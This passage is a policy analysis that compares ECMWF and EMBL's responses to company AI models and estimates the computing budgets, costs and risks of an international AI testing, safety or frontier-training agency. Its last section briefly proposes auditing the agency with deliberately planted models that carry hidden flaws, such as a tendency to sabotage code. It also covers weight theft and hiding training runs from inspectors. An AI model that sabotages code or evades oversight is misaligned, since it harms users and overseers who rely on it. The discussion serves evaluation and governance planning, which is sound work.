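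AIFS forecasts are also less detailed than the physics-based ensemble's, with a grid spacing of 31 kilometres rather than 9. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both ensembles gave early warning of an extreme event but underestimated the rain, AIFS by more.

ECMWF still needs its physics-based model for several jobs:

- It combines new observations into the estimate of the atmosphere from which AIFS starts.
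- It supplies fine detail, many additional variables, and forecasts that link the atmosphere with the ocean and sea ice.
- It produces the reanalyses on which future models will train.
- It is a backup for events that are missing from the training data, such as the effects of a large volcanic eruption.

The first of these jobs caused trouble in May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports a test in which several learned models were given starting conditions from the new version. GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing AIFS all became less accurate, even though the starting conditions had improved, because their developers had tuned them to older versions.

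ECMWF could prepare for the change because it controlled both models. It trained the new AIFS partly on data from a prototype of the upgrade, although AIFS still lost some skill on Arctic temperatures. It stopped running the company models, which were already out of date. A public body that had relied on GraphCast would have had to retrain it or hope that Google DeepMind would do so.

ECMWF may eventually do without the physics-based starting point. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts the weather directly from observations. The centre began moving this system to real-time forecasting in November. An earlier prototype was less accurate than the physics-based model.

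### ECMWF and the companies in late 2026

ECMWF has caught up with the company models of 2022 and 2023, but Google DeepMind has probably moved ahead again. The best evidence comes from hurricanes. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, cites figures from a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center in which Google DeepMind's track forecasts beat all other public guidance that season, as well as the Center's official forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that in October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana. That is only one storm, but the model has now led for two seasons.

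Google's newest general model, WeatherNext 3, is also more detailed. Google says its grid spacing for surface weather is about 10 kilometres, or 5 for variables calibrated against weather stations, and that it reduces errors in rain forecasts by up to 50% compared with physics-based models. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes AIFS ENS as "another strong global AI-weather model" but names Google's own previous model as the one to outperform. Google ran the tests and chose the measures, so the results are weaker evidence than the hurricane figures.

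A company's lead probably doesn't matter very much to the member states. They have a free, dependable forecast that is better than the one they had in 2022, and they can look at Google's as well. ECMWF would be in more difficulty if governments began to ask why they should pay for a second-best model. Its strongest answer would be that companies still build on its data and could stop publishing their forecasts at any time.

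The US weather agency, NOAA, instead adapted Google DeepMind's GraphCast with its own data and launched the resulting global model in December 2025 (Shi, 2026). In August 2026 Google DeepMind also released its cyclone model, which other centres can now adapt in the same way. Adapting a released model is quicker than building one, but the agency then depends on the company to keep releasing new ones.

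### Giving the data away

The real-time data that ECMWF opened in October 2025 is licensed under CC-BY-4.0, so anyone may reuse it, including for profit, as long as they credit the source. Google and Huawei can therefore build products on ECMWF's forecasts for free, while the centre loses some of its income from data sales.

ECMWF could have tried to protect its position by charging for its archive or withholding it from competitors. That might have delayed the companies by a few years, but weather services would have waited longer for better forecasts. Openness also keeps ECMWF useful to its competitors, because a company that gets good starting conditions free has less reason to produce its own. This advantage may not last, since WeatherNext 3 already makes some use of raw observations.

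### AlphaFold and EMBL

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971 biologists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that EMBL-EBI runs with partners in the United States and Japan.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 of these structures and on public databases of protein sequences. The model compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses many such clues to estimate where each atom lies, and it gives every part of the result a confidence score.

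AlphaFold proved its accuracy in 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score above about 90 is close to the accuracy of an experiment.

EMBL and Google DeepMind opened the AlphaFold Database in July 2021 with more than 350,000 structures. A year later it had over 200 million, covering nearly every protein sequence then known. Google DeepMind contributed the model and the computing, and EMBL-EBI hosts the files and helps scientists use them. The structures have the same CC-BY-4.0 licence as ECMWF's data.

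The company's computing was a substantial gift. If each prediction took one minute on one GPU, 200 million predictions would take 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about three years on the 128 chips that trained AIFS ENS in a week.

EMBL could continue much of this if Google DeepMind left. The licence lets EMBL keep and distribute every structure already in the database. The company has also released the code and trained weights of AlphaFold 2, the version behind the database, so EMBL could predict the shapes of new proteins itself, though more slowly. Academic groups have built open models of similar quality.

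EMBL cannot decide what Google DeepMind releases next. When the company announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it offered only a website with a daily usage limit. Six months later it published the code, but it gives the weights only to academics who request them for non-commercial use. The new model also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, and a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to develop medicines. EMBL could not use AlphaFold 3 to build a resource as open as the existing AlphaFold database without Google DeepMind's consent.

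This suggests that a company's generosity depends partly on what the technology is worth to it. A public partner should therefore get a permanent licence to whatever the company shares at the beginning, as EMBL did. A public host also offers some protection if the company changes its plans. In 2022 Meta published its own atlas of more than 600 million predicted structures, and the next year it disbanded the team that made it.

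### Why one caught up and the other became a partner

EMBL could have afforded to train a model like AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind trained on 128 processor cores in about 11 days, so cost does not explain the difference between EMBL and ECMWF. Assembling the team would have been harder, but EMBL also had much less reason than ECMWF to try. ECMWF's members pay it above all for forecasts, and a better forecast from a company threatened that service directly. EMBL had never offered predicted structures on this scale, so AlphaFold added to EMBL's databases without replacing anything its members depended on.

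Timing matters too. A weather service cannot wait while a supplier reconsiders its terms, whereas a biology database can.

### What carries over to frontier AI

| Condition | Weather | Protein structure | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public, made by ECMWF | Public, partly run by EMBL | Largely private |
| Final training run | Under 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Hundreds or thousands of times more |
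| Measure of success | The weather that follows | Blind contest | No single score |
| Company methods | Published, with models | Published at first, later restricted | Mostly secret for the newest models |

The estimates for weather and proteins are upper limits because they assume that every chip ran at its top speed throughout. On the same assumption, the 128 chips behind AIFS ENS would need 25 years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in several governments' rules or draft rules. Better algorithms reduce the computation a frontier model needs, but even a run a tenth of that size would take those chips two and a half years. An agency that wanted to train its own frontier models could not catch up as ECMWF did, with a small team and borrowed machines.

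Data would be nearly as big an obstacle. Anyone can collect text from the Internet, but companies also train on licensed material, conversations with their users, and tasks they have built themselves. An agency would have nothing like ERA5 when it opened. It could build something similar if its treaty gave it the right to test every major model. After a few years it would have comparable test results for many companies' systems, along with reports of accidents and misuse, a record no single developer could assemble. Unlike ERA5, this record would have to stay partly secret, to keep the test questions out of companies' training data.

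The lack of a clear score would be a problem for every kind of AI agency. ECMWF could settle within months whether the companies' claims were true, because forecasts can be checked against the weather each day. CASP did the same for predictions of protein structure. There are good tests of whether a model can write software or solve a mathematical problem, but no test shows that it will behave safely in situations nobody has tried. Outsiders would therefore have trouble checking an agency's claim that its safety methods had caught up with a company's. The agency would need something closer to CASP, with new test cases that neither it nor the companies had seen.

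ECMWF also learned much from reading its competitors' papers and running their models. An AI agency can do the same with models whose weights are public, much as NOAA did with GraphCast. With the newest closed models, it would be in EMBL's position or a worse one, because a company has less to gain from a critical test than from a popular database.

Speed is also a problem. ECMWF took 26 months to put its own AI model into service, and by then the companies had newer ones. Weather services could tolerate the delay because the old forecast still worked, but a testing agency two years behind would be examining models that companies had already replaced. The agency should keep a small team free to study each new kind of system as soon as it appears, as ECMWF did in early 2023, before it had a project or budget for the work.

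## Sizing the computing budget of an international AI agency

An agency that tests AI models would cost about €84 million a year, slightly more than ECMWF's states contribute now. If it also did large-scale safety research, it would cost about €350 million, close to what EMBL spends. An agency that trains frontier models would cost about €3.7 billion. This last figure is by far the least certain because it depends on how large a model the agency wants to train.

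### From 106 years to six months

ECMWF's supercomputer does about 30 petaflops, or 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. If it ran at that speed all year, it would do about 9.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take the machine about 106 years.

That figure exaggerates the gap between public scientific computing and frontier AI, because it compares two kinds of arithmetic. Supercomputer speeds usually refer to operations on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Training a neural network works with much less precise numbers, because each adjustment averages over many examples and later adjustments correct earlier errors. AI chips therefore mostly use 16-bit numbers, which carry two or three digits, or 8-bit ones. The circuits for these are smaller, so more fit on a chip. Nvidia's GB200 can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit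 operations a second, so twelve of them match the headline speed of ECMWF's whole machine, but at lower precision.

LUMI-AI, which EuroHPC ordered in August 2026 for €387.8 million, is a better public machine for comparison. The price covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). The partners have not released final performance figures or said how many years of maintenance are included (Rißka, *LUMI AI Factory*).

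The number of chips is not public either, but the power supply allows a rough estimate. Hardware Compass' *LUMI AI Factory* (2026) puts the site's supply at 23 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads would leave about 20 megawatts for the equipment. If storage and ordinary processors use a tenth of that, 18 megawatts remain for AI chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and network, that is enough for about 9,000 chips.

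LUMI-AI's price suggests a similar size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has modelled the cost of a one-gigawatt American data centre. Its figures imply about $24 million of servers and network equipment per megawatt. At that rate, LUMI-AI's price of about $449 million would buy equipment drawing 18 to 19 megawatts.

If each of the 9,000 chips were as fast as a GB200, LUMI-AI could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 51 days at peak speed. Real training runs are much slower. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that training runs reach 15–35% of peak. At 30%, the run would take 171 days.

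Spread over four years, LUMI-AI would cost €97 million a year before electricity. That is five to six times what ECMWF pays each year for its supercomputer, and LUMI-AI would perform about 750 times as many operations a second at the lower precision.

### What a frontier model takes to train

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*).

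So a machine like LUMI-AI could probably train a model of this size, but it would be worse than Claude unless the agency also had Anthropic's methods. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a new agency would start behind those competitors too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an agency whose methods were a year behind Anthropic's would need about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match a model that Anthropic trained with 10<sup>26</sup>.

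The largest models may also have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, since Anthropic's statement covers only most of them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Nesov is an outsider and has just had to lower earlier guesses. For a frontier agency, 10<sup>27</sup> operations is a reasonable target for the first large run.

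Denain and Wu turn operations into money with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

They use Nvidia's older H800 chip, which peaks at 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and rents for $1.50–3.00 an hour. At 25% of peak and $2.25 an hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. Across the full range of their assumptions, the cost is between about $120 million and $560 million.

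The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model, because companies also spend computing on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. An agency that budgeted only for the final run would therefore have between a tenth and a quarter of the money it needed.

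### The assumptions

The three budgets below use the same prices. The building cost, cooling overhead and average load come from Epoch AI's model. The exchange rate is $1.16 to the euro.

| Item | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | Peak of a GB200 at 16 bits |
| Power per chip | 2 kilowatts | Includes its share of servers and network |
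| Price per chip, installed | €43,000 | LUMI-AI's price divided by 9,000 |
| Life of a chip | 4 years | ECMWF's usual contract |
| Building and power connection | €12 million per megawatt, over 15 years | American construction costs |
| Electricity use | 71% average load, plus 14% for cooling and losses | American AI data centres |
| Electricity price | €100 per megawatt-hour | American industrial users pay about €72 |
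| Ordinary employee | €175,000 a year | ECMWF's average, with pension |
| Technical specialist | €350,000 a year | ECMWF's average plus a large supplement |
| Frontier training engineer | €1 million a year | A guess at a competitive offer |
| Offices, security, storage and travel | 25% of staff costs | A guess, higher than at ECMWF |

The price per chip is the least certain of the hardware figures, because nobody outside the project knows how many chips LUMI-AI will have. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices an Nvidia rack at about $2.5 million. With 72 chips in a rack, that is about €31,000 per chip, excluding the storage, installation and maintenance that the LUMI-AI contract also covers.

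### How many chips each agency needs

Suppose the testing agency gives each new model 10,000 tasks, and the model tries each one ten times, using a million tokens (fragments of words that the model reads or writes) per attempt. That makes 100 billion tokens. A model does about two operations per token for each parameter in use. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time, so the tests would take 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Chips are less efficient at answering queries than at training, so this estimate assumes they run at 10% of peak speed. A thousand chips would then finish in about 100 hours, and could test about 60 models a year at an average load of 71%. If the tasks became ten times longer, the same chips could test only six models a year.

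The safety laboratory keeps those 1,000 chips and adds 9,000 for research, about the estimated size of LUMI-AI. If the research chips averaged 20% of peak speed, they would do about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year. That is enough to train more than a thousand experimental models using 10<sup>23</sup> operations each, so researchers could change one thing at a time and see its effect.

The frontier agency needs about 200,000 chips. At 30% of their peak speed, they would finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 77 days, or about 21% of the year, leaving the rest for experiments and repeated attempts. This split is near the favourable end of what Denain and Wu found, and only MiniMax devoted a larger share of its budget to final runs.

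| | Testing | Testing and safety research | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Equipment power | 2 MW | 20 MW | 400 MW |
| Staff | 200 | 600 | 1,600 |
| **Initial capital (€ million)** | | | |
| Chips | 43 | 430 | 8,600 |
| Building and power connection | 24 | 240 | 4,800 |
| **Yearly cost (€ million)** | | | |
| Chips | 10.8 | 107.5 | 2,150 |
| Building and power connection | 1.6 | 16.0 | 320 |
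| Electricity | 1.4 | 14.2 | 284 |
| Staff | 56.0 | 168.0 | 780 |
| Offices, security, storage and travel | 14.0 | 42.0 | 195 |
| Total | 83.8 | 347.7 | 3,729 |
| **Yearly bill (€ million)** | | | |
| Member paying 20% | 16.8 | 69.5 | 746 |
| Member paying 0.5% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 18.6 |

The staff costs assume 120 specialists at the testing agency, 360 at the safety laboratory and 500 at the frontier agency, plus another 500 people at the frontier agency paid €1 million each. The large member's share is close to Germany's on ECMWF's first contribution scale, and the small member's is the same as Ireland's.

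A testing agency would spend most of its budget on staff and about a sixth on computing, much the same share as at ECMWF. Owning its own chips might not save money. At an assumed price of €5 per million tokens, buying access from a company would cost €500,000 for each model tested, so owning chips would be cheaper only if the agency tested more than about 28 models a year. The best reason to own them is independence from the companies.

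At the frontier agency, computing takes nearly three-quarters of the budget, and the total depends mainly on the size of the training run. A target of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would require ten times as many chips and raise the yearly cost to over €28 billion. The agency would also need more chips to offer the finished model to the public, and more money if it had to license training data.

Each run costs less on newer chips that an agency owns than at Denain and Wu's rental prices, because a GB200 does two and a half times as many operations as an H800 and an owner pays no rental margin. The frontier agency's run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would account for about €580 million of its computing costs, or €58 million for every 10<sup>26</sup>. But these savings disappear if the chips are idle for much of the year.

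### The members' bills

The yearly figures spread the capital over several years, but somebody has to provide it at the start. The frontier agency would need €13.4 billion before its first run, so a member with a 20% share would have to contribute €2.7 billion. If the agency borrowed the whole sum at 5%, first-year interest could reach €670 million. The testing agency needs only €67 million of capital, which a willing host could cover alone.

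Small states already pay about as much each year for shared computing as a small member would pay for the safety laboratory. IT4Innovations puts the Czech contribution to LUMI-AI at €7.37 million, or 1.9% of the contract, which is about €1.8 million a year over four years.

LUMI-AI's funders did not contribute on an income-based scale, however. The machine is part of a project that also includes a quantum computer and a service centre, and Rißka reports that Finland, the host, is paying €250 million of the project's €650 million total. The Czech economy is slightly larger than Finland's. The two countries' contributions do not cover quite the same things, but comparing them shows how much more a country may pay to be the host. An agency's founders could therefore hope for a large contribution from the host, and the other members might pay less than the amounts in the table.

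### Compared with public bodies and companies

| Organisation | Yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Testing agency | €84 million |
| ECMWF, 2024 | About €184 million |
| Testing and safety research | €348 million |
| EMBL, 2025 | €358 million |
| Frontier agency | €3.7 billion |
| CERN for AI plan, average of first three years | €10 billion or more |
| Anthropic, computing only, at the rate of late 2026 | About €34 billion |
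| OpenAI, computing only, planned for 2026 | About €43 billion |

The safety laboratory would cost about as much as EMBL, but without EMBL's grants and other income, its members would have to pay about twice as much as EMBL's do. The frontier agency would cost about 20 times as much as ECMWF.

Even the frontier agency's computing budget is small next to that of a leading AI company. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of the frontier agency's yearly computing budget in about 29 days, the safety laboratory's in a day and a half, and the testing agency's in under four hours. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

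The large cloud companies spend even more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projects that their capital spending on AI will reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156.1 billion for the first quarter.

An agency does not have to match these sums, because companies use much of their computing to serve customers. Their spending on research computing is a fairer comparison. Denain and Wu put this at $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024 and, over a recent twelve-month period, $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax. The safety laboratory would spend about $160 million a year on computing, in the same range as Z.ai and MiniMax, which train and sell their own models. It could not compete at the frontier, but its researchers could build fairly capable models to experiment on.

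### Rival members

ECMWF's members lose nothing when a neighbour gets a better forecast, but members of an agency that trains a frontier model would each be giving their rivals the same capability they receive. A member that already leads in AI has the least to gain, and if contributions are based on national income, it may also pay the most. In an agency of the EU countries, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States, the United States would pay roughly half, so under ECMWF's double-majority rule it could block any budget or machine on its own.

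A cap on contributions would solve the voting problem but raise the other members' bills. The United Nations limits its largest contributor to 22% of the regular budget. Under the same cap, the agency's other members would pay 78% of its budget instead of 50%, an increase of more than half. They could afford that for a testing agency, but much less easily for a frontier one.

Some members might suspect that the safety laboratory is a frontier project in disguise, because its 10,000 chips could together complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five months. The Council could require its approval for any run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which Anthropic now wants regulation to begin, and let every member inspect the machine's logs. Even on all the chips, an unauthorised run would take about two weeks to reach that limit, which is long enough for inspectors to notice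 it.

Members could also break the agreement by running secret projects at home. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a secret project would need less computing than people thought. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, and expects the strongest models still to need at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But a site of about 20 megawatts, which is much easier to hide than one of several hundred, could do that many in half a year. Rivalry between members hinders testing least, because each government wants someone to examine the others' models, although they may argue about the results.

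### Secret weights

An AI agency that kept its model weights secret would need to stop a fairly small file from being copied out of its computers. Nesov's guesses imply that an Opus 4 model has about 3.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 3.6 terabytes and fit on a single large disk.

The agency could slow theft by limiting the speed of the connection out of the secure building. At 10 megabits a second, 3.6 terabytes would take 33 days to copy. Testers could work within that limit because text answers and test scores need very little capacity, but researchers who want to share large sets of results could not. The limit also would not stop an employee from carrying data out on a disk.

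Frontier training is the most exposed, because the agency would create the secret weights itself and use them on a very large machine with many staff. The safety laboratory can keep companies' weights on a small separate cluster and do most of its work on public models. Doubling the offices and security budget would raise the safety laboratory's total by 12%, which its members could probably accept.

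A testing agency can avoid holding model weights if companies admit its staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The plan is voluntary, covers only one company, and creates no legal right of access.

### Export controls and the queue for chips

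An AI agency would almost certainly need American permission to build a large machine. Even LUMI-AI, which the French state-owned company Bull is building, will use accelerators from the American company AMD (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The United States could also charge for permission. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China but takes 25% of the revenue, according to ChinaTalk. If an agency's supplier passed on a similar charge by raising its prices by a quarter, the testing agency would pay €11 million more for its chips and the frontier agency €2.15 billion more.

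Chinese chips are not yet an equal alternative. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That would still be ample for testing, and probably for the safety laboratory, so an agency with China as a member could use both American and Chinese chips for these tasks.

The main obstacle for a frontier agency is getting a place in the queue for chips, because it would compete with buyers such as Anthropic, which has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The amount of hardware is a smaller problem. The agency's chips would equal about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, and Broadcom shipped four times that computing capacity in Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A testing agency can rent 1,000 chips while it waits.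 A frontier agency should not sign a building contract until it has a delivery schedule from a manufacturer and an export licence covering the whole order. The licence should also say which members' citizens may use the machine, because the US government might object to some of them after the chips arrive.

### Chips that age faster

Unlike a weather computer, a frontier AI agency's machine becomes less useful when others build bigger ones, because its purpose is to keep up with AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would grow about fourfold in 14 months and more than a hundredfold in the four years that the agency planned to keep its chips.

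No international budget could grow at that rate. But better algorithms let an old machine do more, so the agency could keep training models that would have been at the frontier a year or two earlier. This would be enough for countries that want an independent model for public services, but not for those that joined to have the most capable one.

If rapid progress forced each agency to replace its chips after two years instead of four, the testing agency's yearly cost would rise by 13%, the safety laboratory's by 31% and the frontier agency's by 58%. The testing agency could avoid most of that increase by using the companies' newest machines.

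### No forecast score

An AI agency would have nothing like ECMWF's forecast scores to show its members, but AI companies have begun to publish a partial substitute that covers the first stage of training. OpenAI and then Anthropic released curves of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during that stage. Kaplan points out that this loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A model can therefore become much more capable, or more dangerous, without any change in the curve.

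*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a broader measure. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the known results. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, the method can compare A with C because B links the two benchmarks. A frontier agency could use these scores to show its members how far it was behind the companies.

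A capability score doesn't measure how well an agency tests models, and nobody can count the accidents its testing prevents. The members could instead have an independent team train models with hidden flaws, such as a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of code, and mix them with sound ones. They would score the agency on the share of flawed models it found and the number of sound ones it wrongly reported. The safety laboratory could use the same exercise to check whether its new methods find more flaws than its old ones. Real models may have flaws that nobody thought to plant, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a record of accurate forecasts. The lack of a reliable score is therefore a bigger problem for testing and safety research than for frontier training.
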